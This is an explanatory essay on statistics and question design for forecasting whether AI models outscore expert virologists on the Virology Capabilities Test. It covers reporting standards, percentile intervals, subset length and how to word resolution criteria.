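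McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how AI companies should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, which the writers revised after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two of the writers work at SecureBio, so the VCT's makers helped write the standard that readers can now apply to the VCT's expert panel.

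Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth one point. Three of them apply to human baselines:

- **The people.** At minimum, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications, including the specific field of anyone described as an expert. Full credit also requires an account of how the evaluators recruited them and of anything likely to bias the sample.
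- **The scores.** The minimum is a suitable summary, such as an average. For full credit the report must add a measure of uncertainty, explain the choice of summary and disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI test, such as giving experts only questions in their own field.
- **The conditions.** A report must state how much time people had and what they could consult. Full credit also requires how the evaluators motivated them, how long a typical question actually took and any sign of poor effort.

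The writers illustrate the conditions with an invented panel that earns $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, and works under a time limit based on a trial with three other experts. They worry as much about weak human scores as about weak model scores, because a panel that doesn't try hard sets an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look riskier than it is. They also refer evaluators to work on human baselines by K. Wei and colleagues (2025), who recommend calculating in advance how many participants a study needs.

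All the required details must appear in the company's own report, even if someone else ran the baseline. A company that quotes the VCT's 22.1% and refers readers to SecureBio for the rest would not meet the standard. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately assess only how fully a report describes a test, so a company could disclose that its panel was three students from one laboratory and still earn full credit for describing the panel members.

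The checklist below combines STREAM's requirements with the other choices that can change a percentile, and applies them to the VCT. The last column gives only the likely direction of each effect because the sizes are unknown.

| Question about the panel | VCT | Likely effect on a model's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| How many experts sat the test? | Probably 36, judging by the published percentiles | Less precise, in either direction |
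| What qualified them? | At least one year of graduate research, average just under six | Up, if senior virologists are better at troubleshooting |
| How did the evaluators find them? | By email and at an American conference | Unclear |
| Had they written any questions? | Some probably had, but not the ones they answered | Slightly down |
| How did they get their questions? | By self-declared specialty | Down compared with random questions, but up if experts overrated themselves |
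| How long did they have? | 15 to 30 minutes a question | Up |
| What could they consult? | Anything except AI models and colleagues | Down because of the internet, up because of the ban on colleagues |
| What did they earn for good answers? | Not given in SecureBio's account | Up, if the incentive was weak |
| Did they work alone? | Yes | Up compared with teams |

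## Computing the percentile and its margin of error

Most experts on the panel answer different sets of questions. To get a single percentile, the evaluators compare the model with each expert separately and count how many experts it outscored.

### One comparison per expert

Suppose the panel has $K$ experts. Expert $j$ answers a matched subset, the questions that fall within that expert's declared specialties, and gets $h_j$ of them right. On the same questions the model gets $m_j$ right. The expert percentile is

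$$P = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_j > h_j] + t\cdot\mathbf{1}[m_j = h_j]\Big)$$

Each term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as a loss for the model if $t = 0$, half a win if $t = ½$, and a win if $t = 1$. "Outscores" suggests $t = 0$, which the examples below use unless otherwise noted. SecureBio reports the share of virologists that each model outperformed, but its summary omits the tie rule and the length of the subsets, both of which can move the result by several points.

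Ranking the model's whole-test score against the experts' scores gives a different percentile. Suppose half of a test's questions come from an easy field and half from a hard one. Specialists score 50% in the easy field and 10% in the hard one, while the model scores 65% and 15%. The model beats every specialist on that specialist's own questions, so its expert percentile is 100. Its whole-test score is 40%, which is above the hard-field specialists' scores and below the easy-field specialists' scores. If the panel is split evenly between the fields, the whole-test method puts the model at the 50th percentile.

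Whole-test scores, which are all the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives, are not enough to compute the percentile. Beam scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, well above a 33% cut-off that is itself higher than the median expert's score. This makes it likely, but not certain, that Beam would outscore most of the experts on their own questions.

### What 38 wins out of 40 can show

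Suppose a model outscores 38 of the 40 experts on a hypothetical panel, which puts it at the 95th percentile. A different 40 experts, recruited and tested in the same way, would probably have given a slightly different result. The percentile is therefore an estimate of the model's true share, which is the share of experts it would outscore on a very large panel of the same kind.

An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true shares that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower limit $L$ is the true share at which 38 or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

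$$\sum_{i=38}^{40}\binom{40}{i}L^{i}(1-L)^{40-i} = 0.025$$

The lower limit is 83.1%. The upper limit, at which 38 or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time, is 99.4%. The result is compatible with a true share well below 90%. A model whose true share was 90% would beat at least 38 of the 40 about 22% of the time.

The formula in most introductory textbooks, the observed share plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, is misleading here. For 38 out of 40, it gives a range from 88.2% to 101.8%. If the model beat all 40 experts, the range would have zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this kind of interval on 80,000 simulated data sets of up to 100 questions each. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation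 for small samples, or a Bayesian one, and regard the exact interval as slightly too wide. For 38 out of 40 the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable for small samples, and so did Arawjo (2026) in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Both papers are about samples of test questions, but the same arithmetic applies to a sample of experts, because each comparison with an expert is also either a win or not.

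Small panels make high thresholds very hard to establish. With 40 experts, beating 39 gives a lower limit of 86.8%, so the model must beat all 40 for the exact interval to lie above 90%. With 35 experts or fewer, even beating every expert is not enough. If the model beat 95% of a panel of 160, the lower limit would be just above 90%.

Whether the interval affects a forecasting question depends on the question's wording. If the criterion is that the model outscores at least 90% of these 40 experts, 38 wins satisfy it and there is no sampling error. The interval matters when someone generalizes the result to virologists beyond the panel. It accounts only for chance in which experts took part, not for bias in how the evaluators recruited them.

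### Longer subsets raise the percentile

The number of questions each expert answers also affects the percentile, even if nobody's ability changes. To see this, suppose that every expert has a 22% chance of getting any question right, that the model has a 44% chance, and that all answers are independent. On a subset of $n$ questions, let $H$ be the number the expert gets right and $M$ the number the model gets right. Both follow binomial distributions, and the chance that the model outscores a given expert is

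$$\Pr(M > H) = \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Pr(M = m)\,\Pr(H < m)$$

This is also the percentile the model can expect on average:

| Questions per expert | Ties count as losses | Ties count as half a win | Ties count as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| 40 | 98% | 98% | 99% |

In this example the model is twice as accurate as every expert, so with unlimited questions it would beat all of them. On 10 questions it beats only about 80% of them, because an expert can easily score well by luck on so few. A forecast with a 90% threshold would usually resolve NO on 10-question subsets and YES on 40-question ones.

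Ties matter most when the subsets are short. On 10 questions, the model ties with about 11% of the experts, so counting ties as wins raises its average percentile from 80 to 91. On 40 questions, it ties with only about 1%.

Real experts differ in ability, so the figures for a real panel would not match the table. But luck still tends to pull percentiles towards the middle, so short subsets make the percentile too low for a model that is better than most of the panel. Two tests with different subset lengths can therefore give the same model different percentiles, and question writers shouldn't reuse one test's threshold for another without checking.

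Evaluators have a good reason to keep subsets short: few volunteers are likely to agree to a 20-hour test. At the VCT's limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question, 40 questions can take an expert that long, while 10 questions take up to 5 hours.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

**Repeated runs.** Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so each run of the test gives its own percentile. Evaluators who do several runs can average the percentiles, or average the model's scores and then compare the result with the experts' scores. These methods can give very different answers. In the 10-question example, averaging the percentiles gives about 80%. If the model had a 44% chance of getting each question right in every run, its average score over many runs would be almost exactly 4.4 right answers per subset, which beats the roughly 95% of experts who got four or fewer.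 Real models get some questions right nearly every time and others almost never, so the difference would be smaller, but a question writer should still say which average counts.

Running a model again on the same questions is no substitute for testing it on more questions. Reflection, Beam's developer, ran each model three times on the 107 text-only questions of the revised VCT and pooled each model's 321 answers. Beam scored 52%. Treating its answers as responses to 321 separate questions would give a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. But if the model tends to give the same answer each time, the second and third runs add little information, and the margin is closer to the 9.5 points that 107 questions would give. At least five of the 12 other models that Reflection tested scored within 4.5 points of Beam, so the ranking of these models and Beam could easily change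 on a new set of questions.

Scoring a model on the best of several attempts can give a much higher result than averaging them. On a DNA-design task from another SecureBio test, Beam succeeded in 82.1% of its attempts but solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report how many runs they did and whether they used a best-of-several method. In their hypothetical example, a model averages 47.3% but scores 68.8% in its best run.

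The exact interval assumes that the 40 comparisons are independent, but the model's answer to one question counts in the comparison with every expert who received that question. In the extreme case, all 40 experts answer the same 10 questions, with the same abilities as before. The model then beats about 62% of the experts on average if it gets three questions right, 84% if it gets four right, and 95% if it gets five right. Two answers can therefore move the percentile by more than 30 points. Matched subsets overlap less, but virologists who work on the same viruses or methods will share many questions, so the true margin of error is wider than the exact interval.

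One remedy is a statistical model that estimates separate effects for each person and each question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used this method to compare features of participants' responses, such as length and clarity. For a panel of experts, the method could estimate each expert's ability relative to the AI model's, and the estimate would depend less on who received which questions. It would need more data than a count of wins, and the result would be harder to explain in a resolution criterion.

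**Correlated questions.** Answers within a subset may also depend on one another. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test groups its 96 questions into 46 scenarios, and a model that misunderstands a scenario will probably miss several questions about it. Matched subsets could have a similar problem because each draws its questions from one expert's specialties. If every pair of answers in a 10-question subset had a correlation of 0.2, the subset would carry about as much information as 3.6 independent questions. Comparing the model and the expert on the same questions helps somewhat, since a hard question is hard for both, but not if the model knows one technique well and another badly. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions fails when the data set is small.

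**Choosing the best result.** A developer that tries several prompts and reports the highest score will tend to report a lucky one. Suppose a model's true share is 85%. With 40 experts and independent comparisons, it has about a 26% chance of reaching 36 wins and passing a 90% threshold. If the developer tries five equally good versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 78%. The real increase would be smaller because all five versions face the same experts and questions. Forecasting questions about "any model" have the same problem, since testing more models makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

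In Arawjo's example, a developer must choose among eight models and five prompts using only 30 test questions. The highest-scoring of the 40 combinations may not be the best. Arawjo's software widens the intervals to account for the number of comparisons and groups results that are too close to separate. A simpler safeguard for a percentile is to choose the prompt using other questions, then run the real test with only that prompt.

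### Other ways to compare a model with experts

**The difference in average accuracy** is the easiest comparison to compute. On the text-only questions, Beam's 52% is 30.9 points above the experts' 21.1%. This difference measures the size of the gap, which the percentile does not, since a model that beats every expert by one question gets the same 100 as a model that beats them all by twenty. But the average doesn't show how the experts' scores are spread. If nine experts score 15% and one scores 85%, all on the same questions, their average is 22%, so a model that scores 20% is below the average but outscores 90% of the panel.

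**The ratio to the typical expert** can make a modest improvement look large. A summary of *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a preprint that tested 27 models, says that o3 performs twice as well as virology experts on the text-only part of the VCT. Under the VCT's all-or-nothing scoring, a model can double the experts' score by judging individual statements only modestly better. The ratio also depends on how hard the test is for people. When experts average 22.1%, a perfect model scores about 4.5 times as high. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports an average human baseline of 40% on OpenAI's set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, where a perfect model could score only 2.5 times as high.

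**The best expert's score** depends heavily on luck when subsets are short, even though it sounds like a demanding standard. In a panel of 40 experts who each have a 22% chance of answering any question correctly, there is about an 86% chance that at least one gets five or more out of ten right. That expert would appear better than a model with a true accuracy of 44%, despite being no more skilled than the rest of the panel.

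**A team or consensus score** is steadier because it does not depend on one person's luck, but it does not show how the model compares with individuals. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the same model card gives 42% for the median expert and 54% for the experts' consensus. All the models in the card score below both figures, but if a model scored 48%, a forecasting question about outscoring half the experts would resolve YES and one about matching the consensus would resolve NO.

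The percentile is the natural choice for a question about how many experts a model can beat. It is more informative when evaluators also publish average scores, because readers can see whether the model beat the experts narrowly or by a wide margin.

### How to leave a margin around a threshold

If a question writer wants YES to mean that the model's true share is probably above the threshold, they can require more wins than the minimum needed to meet it. For a panel of 40, the table gives how many wins are needed to put the lower limit of the exact 95% interval above each threshold.

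| Threshold | Wins needed to reach it | Wins needed to leave a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 27 |
| 80% | 32 | 38 |
| 90% | 36 | 40 |

In the 90% row, a single unlucky comparison makes the model fail. For a panel of this size, 80% is a more practical threshold, because the model can lose to two experts and still pass after allowing for the margin of error. The writer can state the count in the criterion, as "at least 38 of the 40 experts", which also avoids arguments about rounding.

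These counts allow only for chance variation in which experts took part. To limit the other errors, the writer can require at least 20 questions per expert, count ties as losses, and use the median percentile from five runs with a prompt the testers fixed beforehand. If the experts in an existing panel answered fewer than 20 questions each, a strong model's percentile will probably come out too low, so the writer may want to choose a lower threshold.

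## Drafting a question that can be resolved

A first attempt at a question based on an expert percentile might read:

*Will an AI outperform 90% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test by the end of 2027?*

A strict reader could resolve this YES on the day it opens, because o3 outscored 94% of SecureBio's panel in April 2025 and the wording doesn't exclude earlier results. Most forecasters would assume the writer meant a new result, but they would have different results in mind.

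### Five results that would split readers

Suppose the writer adds that only results from 2027 count. Each of these invented results would still divide readers:

1. Evaluators recruit 40 virologists who are more senior than the April 2025 panel. The best model outscores 94% of the old panel but only 34 of the 40 new members, or 85%.
2. A company reports that its model scored 58% on the VCT, against the experts' average of 22.1%, but gives no percentile. Some readers point out that o3 reached 94% with a lower score. Others reply that nobody has reported the share that the question asks about.
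3. A company runs the test itself and announces that its model beat 39 of 40 experts. Nobody outside the company has seen the prompts or the answers.
4. An outside evaluator finds that a model beats 39 of 40 experts, but the company does not release the model until 2028.
5. A model beats 38 of 40 experts. SecureBio then corrects several entries in the answer key and rescores everyone, which leaves the model ahead of only 35, or 87.5%.

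Readers can't tell from a 60% forecast on this draft whether the forecaster doubts that AI will improve enough, or is sure that it will but unsure how the resolver will read the rules.

### Choosing the test and the panel

A test can change between the day a question opens and the day it resolves. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. One question concerned Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. The organisers thought the tasks might change, so they tied the question to the 40 in the original August 2024 paper.

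That still left unclear how to score missing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, notes in a review of her predictions that Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. That is 82%, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives as the final result. With the missing task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%. The difference hardly matters when people forecast a number, but it could change how a question with a threshold of 82% resolves. The question could settle this in advance by counting missing answers as wrong.

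The writer also has to specify the test format, because the expert baseline applies only to the format the experts used. The writer has to say whether questions with images count too, since some evaluations, such as *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, leave them out.

A recent version of the test is usually better, because older questions stop distinguishing between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, but that a smaller set of difficult tasks still distinguishes between models.

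A question about 2027 needs a harder comparison than the April 2025 expert panel. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 has already scored higher than every expert in that panel, so the answer is known for any threshold. Keeping the panel would be easier, since evaluators would only have to run new models, and the results would stay comparable over time, but the question would have nothing left to forecast.

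A new panel can provide the expert baseline, with more senior virologists, more questions for each of them and bonuses for good answers. The question writer has to set the panel's entry rule beforehand, because otherwise an evaluator could change the AI's percentile just by choosing whom to recruit. If 40 experts answer 20 questions each and take up to 30 minutes per question, the panel works for at most 400 hours. At $200 an hour, the rate in an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, that would cost up to $80,000 before bonuses. A platform may need to find a funder before it opens the question.

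The natural statistic is the number of experts the model outscores on their own questions, although average accuracy is easier to find in published reports. With 40 experts, 36 wins would satisfy the original draft, but they only just reach its 90% threshold and leave no margin of error. Keeping the whole margin of error above 90% would require the model to outscore all 40 experts. Requiring 38 wins is more practical and keeps the margin above 80%.

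Another option is to drop the threshold and ask what share of the panel the best model will outscore. Forecasters then lose little if their forecast is off by one expert. But people who want to act on a particular threshold no longer get a single probability for it.

### Models, attempts and safeguards

The number of attempts a model gets can decide the outcome. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count an early o3 score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, because it was the best of five attempts. They argue that working engineers generally cannot see the hidden checks that would show which attempt succeeded. A scientist with a failed experiment has no answer key either, so one answer per question is also the fairer rule for virology troubleshooting tests.

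Spending also matters because a model can often do better with more computing power. Cotra writes that precise predictions about AI need a maximum budget, and when hers are unclear, she allows roughly what a person would charge for the same task. If a question would take an expert half an hour at $200 an hour, the budget would be $100.

Whether to allow web access is harder to decide. The experts could search the internet, so it seems fair to let the model do the same. But the model might find leaked questions or answers, and the evaluator would struggle to show that it had not. Prohibiting web access would make a YES resolution less likely but more credible.

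Whether to include unreleased models depends on what the forecast is for. An attacker cannot normally use a model that exists only inside a company, so someone forecasting next year's risk might exclude it. Someone who wants early warning should include it, because other models may soon reach the same level.

The question writer also has to choose whether the model is tested with safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary user gets, or off, to measure what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that a model tested only with safeguards can look less dangerous than it would be if users found a way around them.

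The VCT's developers also want public models to do worse on this kind of question. SecureBio recommends that these models give no expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* recommends keeping highly dual-use virology skills, which can serve both research and harm, out of public systems. If companies followed this advice, a question limited to public versions might resolve NO while the underlying models kept improving.

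For a question about capability, it is better to test with safeguards off, because blocked answers can only lower a model's score. Evaluators cannot always arrange this. If a model passes with safeguards on, the result still counts as a pass, but a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Who reports the result, and by when

Developers have the best access to their own models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards. But they have reasons to present a result favourably, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that model reports sometimes use a substantially altered version of a published test without explaining the changes. An outside evaluator reduces this risk but may still have ties to the companies. SecureBio, for example, has supplied several developers with training data and lists of dangerous topics for filtering what their models learn. That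 work is meant to make models safer and doesn't disqualify SecureBio, but a report should disclose such ties.

Some results will rest on details too sensitive to publish. For these, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its report. A forecasting question can adopt the same rule, so that the resolver relies on the statement and the test questions stay private.

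The question should also name the kind of document that counts, because websites that track scores are unreliable. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page lists only one model, xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, at 61.0%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page shows 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 and carries a notice that it has not been updated for four months. Both pages report accuracy, so neither could resolve a question about a percentile.

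Even careful organisers miss existing results. Binksmith and colleagues told survey participants that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Such errors would be easier to catch if the background section listed known results and forecasters could suggest corrections.

Separate deadlines for testing and publication solve most problems with dates. If testing must finish by 31 December 2027 and the report must appear by 31 March 2028, a result from late December can still count, and the resolver does not have to wait indefinitely for the report.

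Finally, the question writer must decide what happens if no suitable result appears, perhaps because SecureBio has withdrawn the test. The question could resolve NO, or the platform could annul it and score nobody's forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that someone publishes a suitable study, and an 80% chance that a model passes if they do. The right forecast is then 24% under the NO rule and 80% under annulment. Readers might mistake the 24% for doubt about the model.

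Annulling the question when no study appears gives the more useful forecast, but if evaluators publish mainly impressive results, the published studies will overstate how often models pass. Requiring evaluators to announce a study before testing makes it harder for them to withhold disappointing results. A second question can cover whether any study will appear.

### A fuller version of the question

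With these choices made, the question could read:

> **In the first qualifying study, will an AI model outscore at least 38 of 40 experienced virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)?** The study uses the July 2026 release of the VCT in its multiple-response format, including questions with images. Answers are marked against that release's key, ignoring later corrections, and missing answers and refusals are wrong. The evaluator recruits 40 new participants, each with a doctorate and at least five years of laboratory experience in virology; if more than 40 finish, the first 40 count. Each answers at least 20 questions within their declared specialties, excluding any questions they wrote or reviewed. They work alone, with up to 30 minutes per question, and may use anything except AI models and other people. A model outscores an expert if it gets more of that expert's questions right;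 a tie counts against the model. A model passes if the median number of experts it outscores in five complete runs is at least 38. Before testing begins, the evaluator announces the study, fixes the prompt and names up to five models, including at least one that was new in 2027. Unreleased models are eligible. In each run, a model gives one answer per question, using at most $100 of computing per answer and no web access. Safeguards that block answers about biology are off; if they are on, a pass counts but a failure does not. An organisation independent of the model's developer runs the test, or checks the complete records and confirms the result in writing, and discloses any payments from the developer. Testing takes place between 1 January and 31 December 2027, and a public report giving the number of experts outscored appears by 31 March 2028. The first study to meet these conditions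 resolves the question YES if any of its models passes and NO if all of them fail. If no such study appears, or if safeguards leave no valid failure and no model passes, the platform annuls the question.

If the studies behind the five results otherwise meet the rules, the new question treats them as follows:

| Result | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats 94% of the old panel but 34 of 40 new experts | NO | Only the new panel counts, and the model needs 38 wins |
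| The report gives accuracy but no percentile | Does not count | The report must give the number of experts outscored |
| The developer runs the test without an outside check | Does not count | An independent organisation must run or confirm it |
| An unreleased model beats 39 of 40 | YES | Unreleased models are eligible |
| A corrected key reduces 38 wins to 35 | YES | The July 2026 key decides |

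Under the last ruling, if the old key contains mistakes, the question will resolve on a result that SecureBio no longer accepts. A writer could instead allow corrections for a month after publication, which would give a more accurate result but make forecasters wait. Letting the first study decide also has a drawback, because a model that appears later in 2027 may be stronger.

Any version of the question will leave some judgement to the resolver. The resolver might have to decide whether five years at a vaccine company count as laboratory experience in virology, or whether an evaluator with large contracts from a developer is independent. The platform should name the resolver in advance and let forecasters ask about such cases while the question is open.

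A question with eight clauses may also discourage people from forecasting. A short title with the rules beneath it helps, although people may then forecast from the title alone.

### What forecasting platforms ask

Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative do not appear to have a question that resolves on a VCT score or an expert percentile. The questions that *AI and Biological Risk* collected in 2025 about companies' biological risk thresholds all depended on a company's declaration. They included the question about ASL-3 and one on whether Anthropic would announce a system at ASL-4 or higher by the end of 2025, which had a forecast probability of 7%.

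The RAND Forecasting Initiative's series on who could cause a pandemic has four questions, none about AI. Three ask about start-up funding "according to Labiotech", a biotechnology news site. Naming the publisher leaves little room for dispute about the answer, even if the figure is only loosely related to pandemic risk. The fourth asks how many people will earn research doctorates in "microbiology and immunology fields" in the United States. These graduates are easier to count than virologists, but many of them never work with viruses.

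The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to an expert percentile when it asked about AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The question specifies the test and a demanding human comparison, but the date is less clear. In its summary, the institute asks forecasters to imagine that someone "performed" the evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. The memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* refers to results "achieved" in that quarter. A test of o3 in February 2026 would satisfy the first wording but might not satisfy the second, because o3 had already achieved the result in 2025.

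The shortage may be partly because experts' scores are expensive to collect and evaluators do not publish percentiles on a schedule. By contrast, a company usually publishes its rating of its own model when it releases the model, which costs the platform nothing.

### OpenAI's own rating as the criterion

One such question shows how much trouble a company's rating can cause. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 and concerned whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The question came from a survey by Binksmith and colleagues, where the median forecast was 30%.

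At the time, a model could reach High under OpenAI's rules either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known kind. Epoch AI reports that many forecasters doubted the first and did not expect the second.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules with new ones that dropped the CBRN category and rated biological and chemical capability together. OpenAI said that o3 did not reach High under the new rules, in the same month that SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the expert panel. A percentile question with a 90% threshold would have resolved YES on o3, while a question about OpenAI's rating would have stayed open. The outcomes differ because OpenAI was judging whether the model could meaningfully help novices, and a virology test can inform that judgement but not settle it.

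On 8 May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve AMBIGUOUS because OpenAI had changed how it tracked CBRN. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August, and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

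The question's wording made these announcements hard to classify. OpenAI had treated the models as High but had not quite reported that they scored High, and it had used a category that did not exist when the question opened. A resolver could reasonably decide that the ChatGPT agent announcement met the intent of the question and resolve it YES, because biological threats were part of CBRN and OpenAI had applied the High safeguards. It would be just as reasonable to annul the question on a literal reading.

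The resolutions differ accordingly. Epoch AI and the survey's organisers list the final answer as Yes in their joint review. They quote the old definition of High and judge that GPT-5.2, a later model, "seems to have met this bar". Metaculus still showed no resolution in July 2026, though it had already resolved two related questions YES, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* and *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*. Those were easier to resolve because OpenAI reported the ratings before it changed its rules.

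Epoch AI's reasoning also changes what the forecasters were predicting, from what OpenAI would report to whether GPT-5.2 met the old definition, which informed people could disagree about. OpenAI's precautionary announcements would have been a firmer basis for a YES, since anyone can check that OpenAI made them.

The choice has a large effect on forecasters' scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the answer is YES and 0.09 if it is NO, and annulment removes it from the record. Uncertainty about the ruling may also help explain the movement on Metaculus. The forecast was 40% in July 2025, with nine forecasters, and *AI and Biological Risk* quoted 65% after the release of GPT-5. It was 10% in the unresolved version a year later. With so few forecasters, though, one or two changes of mind could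 have moved it a long way.

A company's declaration can still reflect practical help better than a test score does, because the company can draw on trials with novices, interviews with experts and many tests. That breadth also lets caution, commercial pressure and policy changes affect the rating. A percentile is narrower but easier to check once published.

Writers who want to use a company's declaration can make the question more robust by asking about an action the company takes. They could ask, "Will OpenAI apply the safeguards that its rules require for High biological capability to any model by 31 December 2025, whether or not it considers the capability proven?" They could add that any category covering biological threats counts, whatever its name. With that wording, the release of ChatGPT agent would have resolved the question in July 2025.

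## Resolving a question against the published scores

Suppose a question asks whether any AI model outscores at least X% of the virologists on SecureBio's April 2025 panel. The resolver first has to turn percentiles back into numbers of experts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 puts the panel at 36 people, which matches the estimate from the published percentiles. SecureBio's results from April 2025 therefore work out as follows:

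| Model | Accuracy on the VCT | Expert percentile | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 34 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st | 29 of 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th | 27 of 36 |

A threshold of 50% requires 18 wins, and all three models pass. A threshold of 75% requires 27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 27, so it passes under "at least 75%" and fails under "more than 75%", while the other two pass either way. Only o3 has the 33 wins needed for 90%.

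No model in the table reaches 95%, which requires 35 wins. AI Frontiers places o3 at the 95th percentile, but that figure is probably 34 wins rounded up, so a resolver should not accept it for this threshold.

The resolver can ignore the margin of error around o3's result (81% to 99%) because the question concerns only these 36 people.

### Achieved by, or published by

The deadline is harder to apply than the threshold, because SecureBio tested some models long after their release.

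| Threshold | First model known to pass | Model released | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| 75% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| 90% | o3 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | By April 2026 |

The last row comes from SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, the second model to beat every expert on the panel, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier model that beat 35 experts would also have passed the 95% threshold, so the threshold may have been met sooner.

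With a deadline of 31 December 2024, questions using the 50% and 75% thresholds both resolve YES if the model's release date counts and NO if the date its score was published counts. The choice of date makes little difference at 90%, because o3's release and the publication of its score came in the same month.

Under the "achieved by" wording, someone forecasting the 50% threshold in the summer of 2024 would have been predicting something that had already happened without anyone knowing. A resolver who looked for evidence in January 2025 would have found none and probably chosen NO, and SecureBio's results would have contradicted that ruling three months later. The platform would then have to reopen the question or leave a wrong answer in its records.

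When a question doesn't specify which date to use, there is a case for both the model's release date and the scores' publication date. People who follow AI risk usually want to know when the ability arrived, which favours the release date. But a model cannot outscore a panel until both have taken the test, and anyone can check a publication date. The publication date therefore seems the better default for scoring forecasters, though the release date is better for a history of what models could do.

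The test date is a third possibility, and it doesn't always fall between the other two. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, so the model "achieved" its score before OpenAI released it. SecureBio also tested a pre-release checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. If the question names the released product, the resolver should look for confirmation that the checkpoint is close enough to that product.

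Release dates can be uncertain too, because developers often update a model without renaming it. SecureBio named Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, as the first model to beat the median expert. If SecureBio tested a later version, that date is too early. Cai later said in his December 2025 talk that GPT-4o matched the median expert. This is consistent with SecureBio's account, since GPT-4o came out three months after Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cai did not call it the first.

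The same problem affects Gemini 2.5 Pro. TakeOverBench dates the model to 17 July 2025, three months after SecureBio published the model's score, probably because SecureBio tested a preview. If a question asked whether a Google model released by 30 June 2025 outscores 80% of the panel, a resolver who relied on that date would choose NO, even though the score had been public since April.

Retesting old models can settle some of these disputes. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each one ten times. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, to about twice the experts' level. The best model at the start must therefore have scored less than about half the experts' level, and the scores of models released in between show roughly when models overtook the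 experts. This method works only while developers keep old models available, and a text-only run cannot reproduce a percentile from the full test.

### Scores since April 2025

Later scores come from several organisations, which used different sets of questions and seldom reported a percentile.

| Model | Accuracy | Expert percentile | Questions and set-up | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
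| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Not given | Set-up not given | Listed by TakeOverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | Not given | Set-up not given | Listed by TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Not given | Set-up not given | Listed by TakeOverBench |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61.0% | Not given | Set-up not given | xAI, listed by LLM Stats |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below 52.0% | 100th | SecureBio's version | SecureBio |
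| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 100th | 322 questions, at least 10 runs, content filters off | SecureBio |
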